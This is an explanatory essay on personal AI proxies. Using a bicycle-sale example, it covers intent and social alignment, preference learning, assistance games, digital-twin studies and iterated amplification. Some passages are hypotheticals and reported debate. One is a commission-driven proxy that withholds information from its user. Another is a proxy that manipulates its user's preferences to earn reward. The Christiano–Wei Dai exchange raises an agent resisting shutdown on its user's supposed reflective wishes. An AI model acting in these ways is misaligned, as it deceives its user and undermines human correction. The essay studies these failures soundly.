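# Personal AI proxies: one intent-aligned agent for each person

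## What a personal AI proxy is and what it means to align one

A personal AI proxy is an AI agent that represents one person in dealings with other people and their agents. It may buy and sell, book appointments, negotiate contracts or submit the person's views to a public consultation. The idea draws on economics, where researchers have long studied delegation to employees and brokers, and on the newer field of AI safety, where researchers study how to build systems that pursue the goals people want them to pursue. By late 2026, large technology companies offered simple versions to the public.

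Suppose Ruth wants to sell a bicycle and hands the job to an agent. She tells it that she hopes to get $300 and that she is moving house at the end of the month. The agent writes the listing, answers messages and haggles with Owen, who needs a bicycle for his commute. Ruth is the *principal*, the person the agent acts for, and the agent is her *proxy*. Owen is the *counterparty*, the other side of the deal. If Owen sends his own agent, that agent is the counterparty instead.

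Ruth would take $220 rather than keep the bicycle, and Owen would pay at most $280. Each figure is a *reservation value*, the worst terms a person will accept before walking away. Any price *p* between the two leaves both of them better off than no sale. Ruth gains *p* − 220 and Owen gains 280 − *p*, so the gains add up to $60 whatever the price. Ruth's proxy has to reach a deal and win her a good part of the $60, but pushing hard for the money can lose the deal. If Owen learns that she would settle for $220, he has little reason to offer more, which is why the fiduciary duties of loyalty and secrecy matter in bargaining. Reservation values can also change, and on the last day of the month, with the van outside, Ruth might let the bicycle go for $150.

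### Trying to do what the user wants

The standard definition of alignment for an agent like this comes from Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. In 2018 he wrote that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he restated the definition and called the property *intent alignment*.

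An aligned proxy has to be trying to do what its person wants, but it can be wrong about what that is. Suppose Ruth's proxy believes that she cares most about the price, so it holds out for $300 until the month ends, although she only wanted an empty garage. The proxy was still aligned, because it was trying to do what she wanted. Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant's goal is "whatever this person wants" rather than any particular fruit, so a wrong belief about which fruit the person prefers does not change the goal.

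Now suppose a different proxy sells the bicycle within the hour for $230 because its maker earns a commission on every completed sale. It doesn't tell Ruth that waiting a day would probably have brought $270. This proxy is competent but misaligned. Knowing Ruth better would help the apple-buying proxy serve her, but it would only help this one steer her.

Christiano applies the same standard to asking questions. An aligned proxy decides whether to interrupt Ruth at work by weighing how much the answer matters to her, how sure it already is of the answer, and how much the message would annoy her, though it can get that decision wrong too.

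Separating a proxy's aim from its skill is useful because failures of each need different repairs. But the narrow definition counts some failures that a user would call serious as failures of skill. A proxy can be trying to help and still let a cleverer buyer's agent talk it down to $220, or give Ruth bad advice about what she ought to want. A person who hands over her affairs needs a proxy that is both competent and intent-aligned, and proving that it is one doesn't prove that it is the other.

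The definition is also imprecise, as Christiano admits. There is no agreed test for what an AI system is trying to do, and its training objective is a poor guide. By analogy, natural selection favoured reproduction, but few people try to have as many descendants as possible. "What H wants" is even less precise, because it could mean Ruth's instructions, the preferences her choices reveal, the preferences she would have if she knew more, or her interests.

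Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, break delegation into steps, each of which can fail: the principal works out what she wants, she conveys it, and the agent turns it into the right actions. In their example of a failure to convey, a man on his way out to a party at eleven at night tells his phone to "call Jon". It calls his boss instead of his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan". Under Christiano's definition, this is an honest mistake by the assistant. Korinek and Balwit treat it as a failure of alignment with the operator, so their notion of alignment is somewhat wider than his.

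They also point out that the AI problem differs from the one economists usually study. An estate agent arrives with her own goals, so the seller can only adjust her incentives, say with a percentage of the price, whereas the developers of an AI system help shape its goals. Both kinds of agent need some discretion, though. If Ruth insists on approving every message to every buyer, the proxy saves her very little work, but a misaligned proxy can abuse any freedom she gives it.

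### Whose intent, and whose values

Christiano defines intent alignment relative to an operator, H, but does not specify who the operator is or how many there are. H could be Ruth, or it could be the company that built the agent, a government, or an electorate, provided that "what H wants" means something for a group. A billion proxies with one principal each could all satisfy the definition, and so could a single system that serves everybody. Choosing between one agent per person and one agent for all is therefore a separate decision, which solving intent alignment would not settle. Korinek and Balwit find the same gap across the field, where authors write about AI that pursues "our" goals but seldom say who "we" are.

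An alternative target is *value alignment*, in which the AI system pursues good values directly, whoever is giving it instructions. Suppose the bicycle's brakes are badly worn and Ruth tells her agent to keep quiet about them. An agent that aims only to do what Ruth wants would comply, while a value-aligned agent would tell Owen anyway or refuse the job.

Seth Herd, who writes about the alignment of advanced AI, argues that personal intent alignment is easier than value alignment and likelier to come first, though he considers value alignment better almost by definition. Personal intent alignment requires no theory of human values, only a rough grasp of what one person wants now, which language models already have. It also tolerates error, because a user can tell the agent to stop, ask it to explain what it is aiming at, and have its developers correct it. A system that acts on its own slightly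 wrong idea of the good has no comparable reason to stop or accept correction. Herd also argues that the people who build powerful AI will tend to prefer their own wishes to an average of everyone's. The drawback he sees is that "fallible, selfish humans" remain in charge, and the room for conflict and misuse grows with the power of the agents.

The argument from correction is persuasive in the bicycle example because Ruth can read the offers and see the price. It weakens as proxies take on work that their users cannot check. Iterated amplification, a method of training AI under AI-assisted supervision, aims to solve this problem.

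The two targets also overlap more than their names suggest. A proxy that understood Ruth well might know that she would be horrified if Owen crashed, and it would mention the brakes to her for her own sake. The more of a decent person's settled wishes a proxy takes into account, the more it behaves like a value-aligned agent. But if the principal has thought about Owen's safety and does not care, the two kinds of agent will behave differently, however well the proxy understands its user.

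Korinek and Balwit describe this remaining gap as the difference between *direct alignment* and *social alignment*. An AI system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference lies in externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and whom the beneficiary does not compensate. Their examples include selling goods on false pretexts, so the silence about the brakes counts as an externality.

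They illustrate the distinction with two versions of an example. In both, Mark builds the same recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it makes politics more polarised. In the first version, he is dismayed because he never wanted this. He gave the system too narrow a goal, so direct alignment has failed. In the second, he learns of the effect and carries on. The system is doing what its operator wants, so the failure is one of social alignment.

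A system would be socially aligned in the full sense only if society had a complete ranking of the options and operated the system itself. Society would then be H, and social alignment would be the same problem as direct alignment. Korinek and Balwit offer this only as a benchmark, because no such ranking exists. Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Kenneth Arrow later proved that, with three or more options, every voting rule that meets a few modest conditions can fail to produce a consistent ranking unless one person dictates the result. Society still has a partial ordering, made up of the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. Korinek and Balwit call an AI system socially aligned if its choices never contradict that ordering, and they expect larger groups to agree on less.

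In the bicycle sale, the partial ordering covers the dangerous brakes, because nearly everyone thinks a seller should mention them. It doesn't cover how to split the $60, because people don't agree on whether Ruth or Owen should have the larger share, and most societies leave that to the two of them. A proxy that discloses the brake problem and then bargains hard is probably aligned in both senses.

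The essay *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* takes a much harder line. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would be far more dangerous if developers aligned it with its operators' intent than with democratically determined values. It also argues that solving intent alignment first could leave the world worse off than solving neither. The essay is concerned with existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and the worry is serious for an agent that could help its operator build a weapon. The proposal is incomplete as a target for everyday proxies, because democratic values settle the question about the brakes but give very little guidance on the price.

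### Many proxies, one coordinator, and the case in between

In a world of many proxies, each person has an agent that answers only to them. Ruth's proxy and Owen's settle a price by bargaining, within the law. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) calls a setting *multi-principal* when two or more independent people or organisations each have an agent and none has authority over the others' agents. In one of its examples, three relatives' agents plan a five-day family holiday, and one argues for camping while another wants a boutique hotel. If all three agents belonged to one person, that person could decide, but here nobody can, so the family needs a compromise, a rule agreed beforehand or an arbiter. There is also less trust, because an agent may have reason to misreport the facts, so each side needs records it can check for itself.

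Qian and colleagues argue that the common technical standards for connecting agents assume a single owner, and they propose a protocol for agents with different owners. Agents announce what they plan to do before they do it, software flags overlapping plans, and people settle any conflicts the agents can't. In a trial with three agents reviewing shared code, the work took about 27 seconds under the protocol, compared with about 132 when the agents worked in turn and a human mediated. Nearly all of the saving came from less waiting. But agents reviewing the same code have roughly the same goal, while Ruth's and Owen's do not, so the result is weak evidence about negotiation. Even fully independent proxies need some shared machinery. This protocol relies on one shared program to put messages in order and enforce the rules on who may settle a dispute.

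The opposite arrangement is a single *coordinator*, one AI agent that receives every user's request and acts for all of them. Ruth tells it that she has a bicycle to sell, and Owen tells it that he needs one. If both are candid about her $220 minimum and his $280 maximum, it can identify a worthwhile sale without any haggling. It still has to set a price. A common rule in welfare economics is to maximise the sum of everyone's gains, but here the sum is $60 at every price in the range, so the rule doesn't determine a price. Maximising the smaller of the two gains gives $250. Favouring whoever is worse off overall might give $220, if Owen is much the poorer. The coordinator removes the bargaining, but somebody has to choose the rule for this sale and for every other dealing between its users.

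A mixed case lies between the two, where personal agents all run on one company's model. Ruth's agent and Owen's may share nearly everything and differ only in a *personal layer*, the part specific to each user, such as a memory, a set of instructions, a model of the user's preferences or a small set of added weights. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, operates and controls a system, and remark in passing that these could be different parties. In the mixed case, the company creates the model and keeps a good deal of control over it, while the user gives the orders, so the H in "what H wants" could be either the company or the user.

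The large consumer products of 2026 are of this mixed kind. OpenAI announced its *dots* on 29 September. *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents and "an extension of you", with permissions and approvals to keep the user in control. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that every dot runs on the same model, GPT-6 Astra, but that each has its own cloud computer with a browser and can connect to over 4,000 apps through plugins. OpenAI first offered dots to Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise subscribers. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, the advertised tasks include scheduling meetings and arranging travel.

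Google's counterpart, Tasks in Gemini, reaches more people. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced on 17 November that the feature was now free in six countries. It began in May as Gemini Spark, for paying subscribers only (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*), and it can now phone businesses, make appointments and buy things. The calling technology comes from a system that Google introduced in 2018, according to Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini*.

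Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes some errands Gemini ran for Woodward. It rang two car dealerships at once, immediately told them it was an AI, waited on hold and booked a service in under five minutes. It also compared phone chargers, asked him about wattage and colour, and found a $10 discount code before it paid. These errands involved posted prices and demanded less of the agent than haggling with Owen would. Users can set a hard spending cap before a purchase. This roughly resembles a reservation value, but it only limits what the agent may spend, and the agent can't infer from it whether the user would be happy to pay that much.

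## What a proxy must learn about its user, and how well current agents learn it

A spending cap gives an agent one number about its user. To sell the bicycle as Ruth would want, her proxy needs a good deal more, and she will volunteer only some of it:

- The goal of the task. Ruth wants the garage empty by the end of the month, and the money comes second.
- Trade-offs between goods. She would take $20 less from a buyer who can collect tonight, but not $100 less.
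- The limits of its authority. The proxy may agree to any price above $250 without checking with her. It may not throw in her helmet or accept payment in instalments.
- What must stay private. A buyer needs her address to collect the bicycle, but he has no need to know her lowest price or that she is moving because of a divorce.
- Obligations to others. She promised a neighbour first refusal, and she owes any buyer the truth about the brakes.
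- When to ask. She would welcome a message in the middle of a meeting if a good buyer is about to give up, but not if he only wants to know the colour of the pedals.

Ruth could write some of this down in a minute. The trade-offs are harder, because she has probably never worked out how much she would pay to avoid an evening's delay.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turned much of this list into written instructions for a test of negotiating agents. Each agent receives a task and a mandate with two thresholds. It may accept offers above the higher threshold on its own, must ask about offers between the two, and must never accept anything worse than the lower one (the reservation value). In 28% of the situations, it also needs consent before it shares certain documents, and in 47% the mandate forbids it to mention one tempting fact. In 30%, the simulated principal tightens the reservation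 value at the third turn, so accepting a price that was allowed at the start can then breach the mandate.

The agents in Liu's test are given these wishes, including the user's rule about when to ask for approval, and only have to respect them. Even so, the 17 models, all with downloadable weights, closed a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes, depending on the model. Liu ran them with step-by-step reasoning switched off or turned down, so they might do better in ordinary use.

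### Learning from choices

People often find it easier to choose than to explain, so a proxy can learn from what its user picks. The usual model gives every option *a* a score u(*a*), which stands for how much the person wants it, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(*a*) − u(*b*))))

This is called the Bradley–Terry model. If two options have equal scores, the person picks each half the time. If the scores differ by 1, she picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. The proxy learns the scores by finding the values of u that make the observed choices most probable. If Ruth takes the quick sale in three out of four similar choices, the quick sale scores higher by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

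The same calculation also shows how a user makes trade-offs. Suppose Ruth is as likely to pick $230 today as $260 in three days. The two options then have the same score, so avoiding the three-day wait is worth $30 to her, or $10 a day if each day bothers her equally. The proxy can apply that rate to offers she has never seen.

The formula makes the strong assumptions that Ruth has one stable set of scores and that her errors around them are random, with fewer errors when more is at stake. But people's errors are often biased in one direction. If the first message she reads offers $300, she may turn down a later offer of $220 that she would have accepted the day before, and the fitted scores will wrongly show a dislike of $220.

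It also confuses what she wants with what she believes. Ruth might accept an offer of $180 because she thinks nobody else will write, while her proxy has forty unread enquiries. A proxy that learned from this choice alone would conclude that she cares little about money, when she needed to be told about the enquiries.

The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. We therefore can't tell from Ruth's choices whether she wants the sale more than Owen does. This is harmless for a proxy that serves only her, but a coordinator adding up gains across people would need another source for that comparison.

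The proxy also has little data to learn from. Most people sell a bicycle once or twice in their lives, so the proxy has to infer Ruth's preferences partly from her choices about other things or from other people's choices about bicycles. Developers commonly fit a single set of scores to comparisons from many people, which averages away the differences between users that a proxy most needs to know.

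### Why an uncertain proxy asks

An agent that fits scores to Ruth's choices and then treats those scores as the truth has no reason to consult her again. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley described an alternative in 2016, which researchers now call an *assistance game*. It has two players, a person and a machine, and both receive the same payoff, which is how well things go by the person's standards. Only the person knows those standards. The machine starts with a probability for each thing she might want and revises these probabilities as she talks and acts. Its payoff depends on what she wants, so it gains by finding out, and it may do so by asking, waiting or taking a small step that it can undo.

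The person also has a reason to act in ways that teach the proxy their preferences. Ruth might reject a silly first offer herself, instead of leaving it to the proxy, so that it learns what she considers silly.

Suppose the end of the month is near and a buyer offers $180. Two weeks ago Ruth would not have gone below $220. The proxy now thinks there is a probability of 0.7 that the move has brought her down to $150, and a probability of 0.3 that she still wants $220. If it accepts without asking, she gains $30 in the first case and loses $40 in the other:

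0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 40 = 9

If it asks first, it sells only when her limit is $150, and otherwise turns the offer down, which leaves her no better or worse off:

0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 0 = 21

Asking is therefore worth $12 more than accepting, so the proxy should message her if she would pay less than $12 to avoid the interruption. The whole $12 comes from avoiding a 0.3 chance of a bad sale that would lose her $40.

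The value of the question depends heavily on how unsure the proxy is. Keeping the offer at $180 and changing only the probability that Ruth still wants $220 gives these figures:

| Probability that she still wants $220 | Best choice without asking | Worth without asking | Worth if it asks | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | accept | $26.50 | $28.50 | $2.00 |
| 0.30 | accept | $9.00 | $21.00 | $12.00 |
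| 0.43 | refuse (almost a tie) | $0 | $17.10 | $17.10 |
| 0.70 | refuse | $0 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| 0.95 | refuse | $0 | $1.50 | $1.50 |

The value of asking the user is highest when the proxy can hardly decide between accepting and refusing, and falls to nearly zero as the proxy becomes almost sure. A language model doesn't have to calculate this value explicitly, as long as it asks in roughly the cases where the calculation would favor asking.

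The example favors asking because it assumes that the buyer will wait for Ruth's reply and that her reply is correct. If she is busy and gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking first is worth $17.70 instead of $21, and the question is worth $8.70. A single question can cover many offers. If the proxy asks on Monday for the lowest price she would accept that week, it can handle the next dozen buyers without asking again. The two thresholds in Liu's mandates are answers of this kind, collected in advance. Asking uses only one of an agent's ten turns in that test, but a real user who got a message about every offer would soon mute the agent.

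The main weakness of this approach is that the proxy decides whether to ask based on its own probability estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose the true chance that Ruth wants $220 is 0.3, but the proxy has misread her and puts it at 0.05. It will value the question at $2, decide not to bother her, and sell. A proxy that is completely certain has no reason to ask, even if it is wrong. Uncertainty makes an agent defer to its user only if the agent recognizes how little it knows about her, and studies of language models that imitate real people give some reason to doubt that it will.

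### How much of the user to learn

Paul Christiano distinguishes between *narrow* and *ambitious* value learning. A narrow learner learns the user's present subgoals, such as that Ruth wants to sell by the end of the month, would rather not have strangers in the house and doesn't want to offend her neighbour. An ambitious learner tries to work out everything she values and act on it. It might notice that her new flat is two miles from her office along a river path, conclude that she would be happier and healthier if she cycled, and let the sale fall through without telling her why.

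The ambitious learner could well be right about the cycling. But if it is wrong, Ruth will have trouble finding out, because she sees only that no buyer turned up. She can usually recognise a narrow learner's mistakes, such as a pick-up time that clashes with her dentist appointment.

A separate question is whether the proxy should follow what Ruth says she wants or her *preferences on reflection*, meaning what she would want after careful, well-informed thought. She may say she won't take less than $300, then change her mind when she learns that ten similar bicycles sold last month for about $240. Reflection makes her wish about the price better considered, but the wish is still narrow. Moving from narrow to ambitious learning would instead change how much of her life the proxy takes into account.

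These two distinctions got mixed up in a long 2019 online exchange between Christiano and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI. Christiano had been examining the idea that people with aligned AI could gain as much lasting influence over the future as an unaligned AI with similar resources. Wei Dai objected that an assistant that respects its user's short-term preferences also respects her mistakes, and so would lose out to an AI that plans far ahead for its own goals.

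Christiano answered that he meant a broader kind of short-term preference than an instruction to start a car company. He had in mind something closer to "make me money", along with keeping the user in control of the company and its profits. Wei Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower things, such as an agent that takes whichever action its user would approve of, or one that imitates her. He suspected that a vague term let Christiano use a narrow sense when arguing that such agents are safe and a broad sense when arguing that they can compete.

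Christiano replied that the narrow methods were candidates for one step in training, and that he had never expected them to exceed the abilities of the person supervising. The finished agent would learn from a more capable system. He also said that by "preferences" he had meant preferences on reflection. By "short-term" he meant that they were about the near future, such as who controls the money next year, not that the user had formed them hastily. He agreed that the wording was confusing and later accepted that he had used "narrow" loosely in one earlier essay, but he doubted that the confusion hid an important problem.

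The clarification led to another difficulty. Researchers call an AI system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Wei Dai pointed out that an agent that follows its user's reflective preferences might decide that Ruth would want it to keep running if she thought about it properly, and so resist when she tries to switch it off. Christiano agreed that satisfying someone's reflective preferences is not the same as being corrigible. He suggested that developers might want to always enforce corrigibility, for robustness, even when the user would not want it on reflection.

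Wei Dai then said the agent would also have to start from an accurate picture of Ruth and learn how she reflects, since a wrong method could lead it to conclusions she would never reach. Christiano agreed that the agent would still have to be trying to do the right thing, and that failing at this is the main way such a system would go wrong. He regarded idealised reflection as the best available way to find out what someone really wants, but not as a definition of it, because a particular process of reflection could turn a person into somebody whose values she now rejects.

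Wei Dai was right that the term had carried more than one meaning. Christiano's clarification removes most of the inconsistency, but neither Ruth nor her proxy can observe the target it defines. This matters little in the bicycle sale. If Ruth has set a floor of $220 and the proxy believes she would accept $180 if she understood the market, it can keep to the floor, show her the recent prices and let her decide. The dispute matters more for work she couldn't judge even with the evidence in front of her, because then the proxy has to rely on predicting what she would think.

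### Five minutes of conversation: Project Swap

*Project Swap* (2026) directly measures how much a current agent learns from a short conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it on 24 September. Employees in six of its offices each brought in a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they like to read. Each then sent a Claude agent onto an open trading floor to pitch books and negotiate trades with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy.

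The participants also ranked ten books by how much they interested them, and the researchers compared each agent's ranking with its person's. After a five-minute chat, the rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for so short a conversation. Still, given two of the books at random, an agent would choose the one its person liked less almost two times in five.

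The figure probably needs adjusting in both directions. An agent that knew only which books most people enjoy would also beat the coin, so some of the 11-point advantage may be general knowledge about books. A perfect score isn't a fair target either, because a person who ranked the same ten books again a month later would reverse some pairs.

A participant could end up with a dull book because her agent bargained badly or because it sought a book she didn't want. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. Similarly, in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an earlier market among its staff with interviews of under ten minutes, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well, but it didn't know he had the snowboard, which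 it could have learned by asking one more question.

The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions to the agents. The model affected the outcome of an agent's negotiations more than the instructions did, so a user with a weaker model probably can't make up for it by telling her agent to bargain harder. An agent with a stronger model still needs information about what its user wants, because otherwise it could bargain skilfully for the wrong book.

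Anthropic's staff were swapping books they no longer wanted, a friendly setting with tiny stakes. Learning what somebody likes to read may also be easier than learning what she would give up for a quick sale, because people enjoy talking about books and have practice doing it.

### Digital twins: does more information help?

If the agents in Project Swap mainly lacked information, an obvious remedy is to give them more. Researchers have tried this on a large scale with *digital twins*, language models that receive a lot of material about one real person and predict how that person would answer questions. A twin isn't a proxy, because it doesn't act for anyone, but a proxy has to make similar predictions when it guesses its user's wishes.

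Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for two hours each. They gave the interviews to language models and tested how well the models could predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a framework for studying AI copies of personalities, explains that the best-known result, 85% accuracy, is a normalised figure. People don't always answer a survey the same way twice, so Park and colleagues had the participants answer again two weeks later and divided the model's accuracy by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. If Ruth gives the same answer on 80% of questions and her simulation matches her on 68%, the simulation scores 85%.

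That is a sensible baseline, because it doesn't penalise the twin for Ruth's own inconsistency. It also matters how much better the twin does than a model given only demographic facts such as age, sex and region. In the figures that *Identity from the Outside* uses, such models scored about 70%, so the interview added roughly 15 points. A revised version of the study, summarised under the title *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, has a smaller gap. Models scored 74% with only demographic facts, 83% with the interview and 82% with survey answers. Combining the interview and survey answers raised the score only to 86%.

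A second group, led by Olivier Toubia, collected answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 Americans and made the data public. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting twins were 71.7% accurate on held-out questions, or about 87.7% of the human benchmark. These figures imply that the participants scored only about 82% when they answered again.

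These results suggest that a well-informed model can predict a person nearly as well as her own answers allow, but a larger test of the same twins suggests otherwise. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited Toubia's participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects including privacy, luxury goods and hiring algorithms. Each twin had its person's full record of over 500 answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and answered the same new questions as the person.

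Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a 1-to-7 scale and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.833. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
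|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question, with no facts about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record improved accuracy over random guessing by 0.119. A model given no information about the person already achieved 0.105 of that gain, and demographic facts added 0.012. The remaining answers, which took people almost two and a half hours in total to give, added 0.002, which was not statistically significant. The twins' correlations were higher with the full record than with demographics alone, but Peng and colleagues note that a correlation of about 0.2 is comparable to the one between people's height and their intelligence.

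The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across the different questions that one person answered. A model can do well on that measure by knowing what nearly everyone thinks, such as that most people prefer a day off to a parking fine. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, where this general knowledge doesn't help. The book rankings in Project Swap compare different books for one person, so an agent may also do well on them by knowing which books are popular.

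Peng and colleagues also raise two doubts about the earlier tests. The models may have seen the questions in training, since they came from well-known surveys and experiments, and outsiders can't check how much the interviews in Park's study overlapped with the questions that followed. Peng and colleagues used much new material in their own studies, which makes their test a better guide to a proxy's work, since a proxy will constantly meet situations that its user has never discussed.

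Wang and colleagues reached a similar result in September 2026 by reconstructing 12 behavioural studies from Toubia's data. The twins could reproduce average human effects while providing little information about which individuals differed from the average. They use a thought experiment to explain how this can happen. If a set of simulated answers matches the population perfectly and is then shuffled so that each person gets somebody else's, the average stays the same but the information about individuals is lost. That might not matter to a pollster, but it would matter to Ruth and Owen if their proxies were swapped in this way.

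Many of those 12 tasks had no obvious connection to the facts in a twin's record, so Wang and colleagues added a study where a person's own party is clearly relevant, which asked how Americans think the opposing party sees them. They also tried newer models and richer descriptions of each person, which improved some measures of performance, but not reliably enough to let researchers survey fewer real people.

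Personality questionnaires show the same pattern. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in a questionnaire as a particular person would, given either text from that person or the person's true scores on the five standard personality traits. Many set-ups had low average error only because they stayed close to the population average, which is near most people's true score. Researchers can detect this by looking at people with unusually high or low traits, for whom the average is a bad guess. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits.

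A proxy could serve a typical person of Ruth's age and income while appearing to serve Ruth. Peng and colleagues list stereotyping among the distortions they found, along with a tendency for twins to be more rational than people. A twin of Ruth might hold out for another $20 when she would happily give up $20 to finish the sale. A typical answer is usually good enough, because most sellers want more money and fewer messages, but it fails users with unusual wishes, who have the most to gain from an agent of their own.

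These studies probably understate how well proxies can do in one respect, because a proxy can ask its user questions, while a twin has to answer from its record. Asking Ruth the lowest price she would take this week is likely to help a proxy more than 500 answers about her personality. But she benefits only if the proxy can detect when it is guessing, and a model that drifts towards the average person's answers without detecting it will ask too little.

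### Does the proxy change what it is learning?

All of this assumes that Ruth's preferences stay fixed while the proxy studies them. Critics of preference learning object that an agent that talks to its user every day also shapes what she wants. They add that an agent rewarded for satisfying her could earn that reward by making her preferences easier to satisfy.

If Ruth's limit really is $220 and the proxy accepts the $180 offer, she loses $40. But if the proxy first spends a week telling her that bicycles are hardly selling, and her limit falls to $150, the same sale is a gain of $30 by her new preferences. A developer who trained the proxy on users' ratings after a sale would be rewarding it for those messages. The standard assistance game doesn't remove the problem, because it assumes that the person's goals stay the same whatever the machine does. In practice, a question can also be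 a nudge, as when a proxy asks Ruth whether she would take $180 and adds that most sellers do by this point in the month.

Experiments show that language models can change people's opinions. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those people argued for that side more often, and their opinions in a survey afterwards had also shifted towards it. Much like a proxy, the assistant was there to help people write, not to debate them. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations with the models changed people's stated views. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little compared with how the developers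 had trained and prompted the model, so a proxy would not need to know Ruth especially well to influence her.

In both experiments the researchers deliberately set up the models to favour a position. The results show that a proxy could change its user's preferences, for example if its maker earned a commission on quick sales. They don't show how much an agent with no such aim would shift preferences by accident, or whether political opinions shift as easily as the price someone wants for a bicycle.

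Such a shift would be hard to spot in a single user. Even with no proxy involved, the participants in Toubia's study scored only about 82% for consistency with their own earlier answers, so a change in Ruth's lowest price could be due to the proxy, the approaching move or no particular cause. A developer could detect a shift by comparing large groups of users with and without the agent and checking whether their preferences diverge in a direction that benefits the company.

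Judging the proxy by the preferences Ruth had at the start would remove its incentive to talk her into a lower price, but it would also penalise honest advice. If bicycles are hardly selling, she should be told, and she may well want to lower her price. Advice differs from manipulation in that the information is true and she would still accept the change in her preferences if she knew how it came about. A proxy could help her judge this by recording her limit before it gives any advice, and later showing her what changed and on what evidence.

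## How amplification would train an assistant for one user

Ruth can check how a bicycle sale went, but she would find it much harder to check a proxy's advice on a pension or a forty-page employment contract. If developers trained the proxy on her ratings of such advice, it would learn to give advice that looks good to her. To address this problem, Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification (usually called iterated amplification), which gives whoever supervises the training a team of AI assistants to help them judge work they couldn't judge alone.

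### The training loop

The *overseer*, written H, is whoever supplies the judgements that the system learns from. In outline, the loop is:

```
A = a model trained to imitate H
repeat:
    team = H working with many copies of A
    A = a model trained to reproduce what the team does
```

The first model can do roughly what H can do, but it runs faster, and developers can run many copies of it at once. In the *amplification* step, H splits a question that is too hard for her alone into parts, gives each part to a copy of the model, and settles on an answer once the copies report back. The team is slow and expensive, so in the *distillation* step developers train a new model to produce the team's answer directly from the question. H then works with copies of the new model on harder questions, and the process repeats with the same H and better assistants each round.

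AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned in a similar way. A neural network suggested moves, a slow search used the network many times to find a better move, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choice. But personal advice has no score like winning or losing at Go. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) explains that the goal is implicit in how H splits up questions and weighs the answers. The model has to learn H's standards from these choices while it is learning to be competent.

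Each round also loses some ability, because the new model copies the team imperfectly. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a summary that includes Christiano's comments, expresses this as arithmetic. A model that starts with ability X gains *a* from amplification and loses *d* in distillation, so the round ends at X + *a* − *d*. The round is worth running only if *a* is larger than *d*.

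Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, illustrated the scheme in 2018 with a superhuman personal assistant. Developers first train a model to write emails and arrange meetings as H, a capable human assistant, would. H then has one copy of the model find the best time for the client's recurring team meetings, another work out what the client should eat for lunch and another balance the client's budget. With the copies' help, H makes much better decisions than she could alone, and the next model learns to match those decisions.

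Each round is meant to preserve alignment. If H is trying to help and the first model only imitates her, each copy should be trying to help too, and so should the whole team. A model that faithfully reproduces the team would then have the same aim, and the argument could be repeated with a more capable assistant. For this to work, Cotra writes, neither step may introduce a new aim, and at least some people must be able to keep improving their work by delegating, however hard the problem gets. She also describes the two steps as slots in a template that nobody yet knew how to fill.

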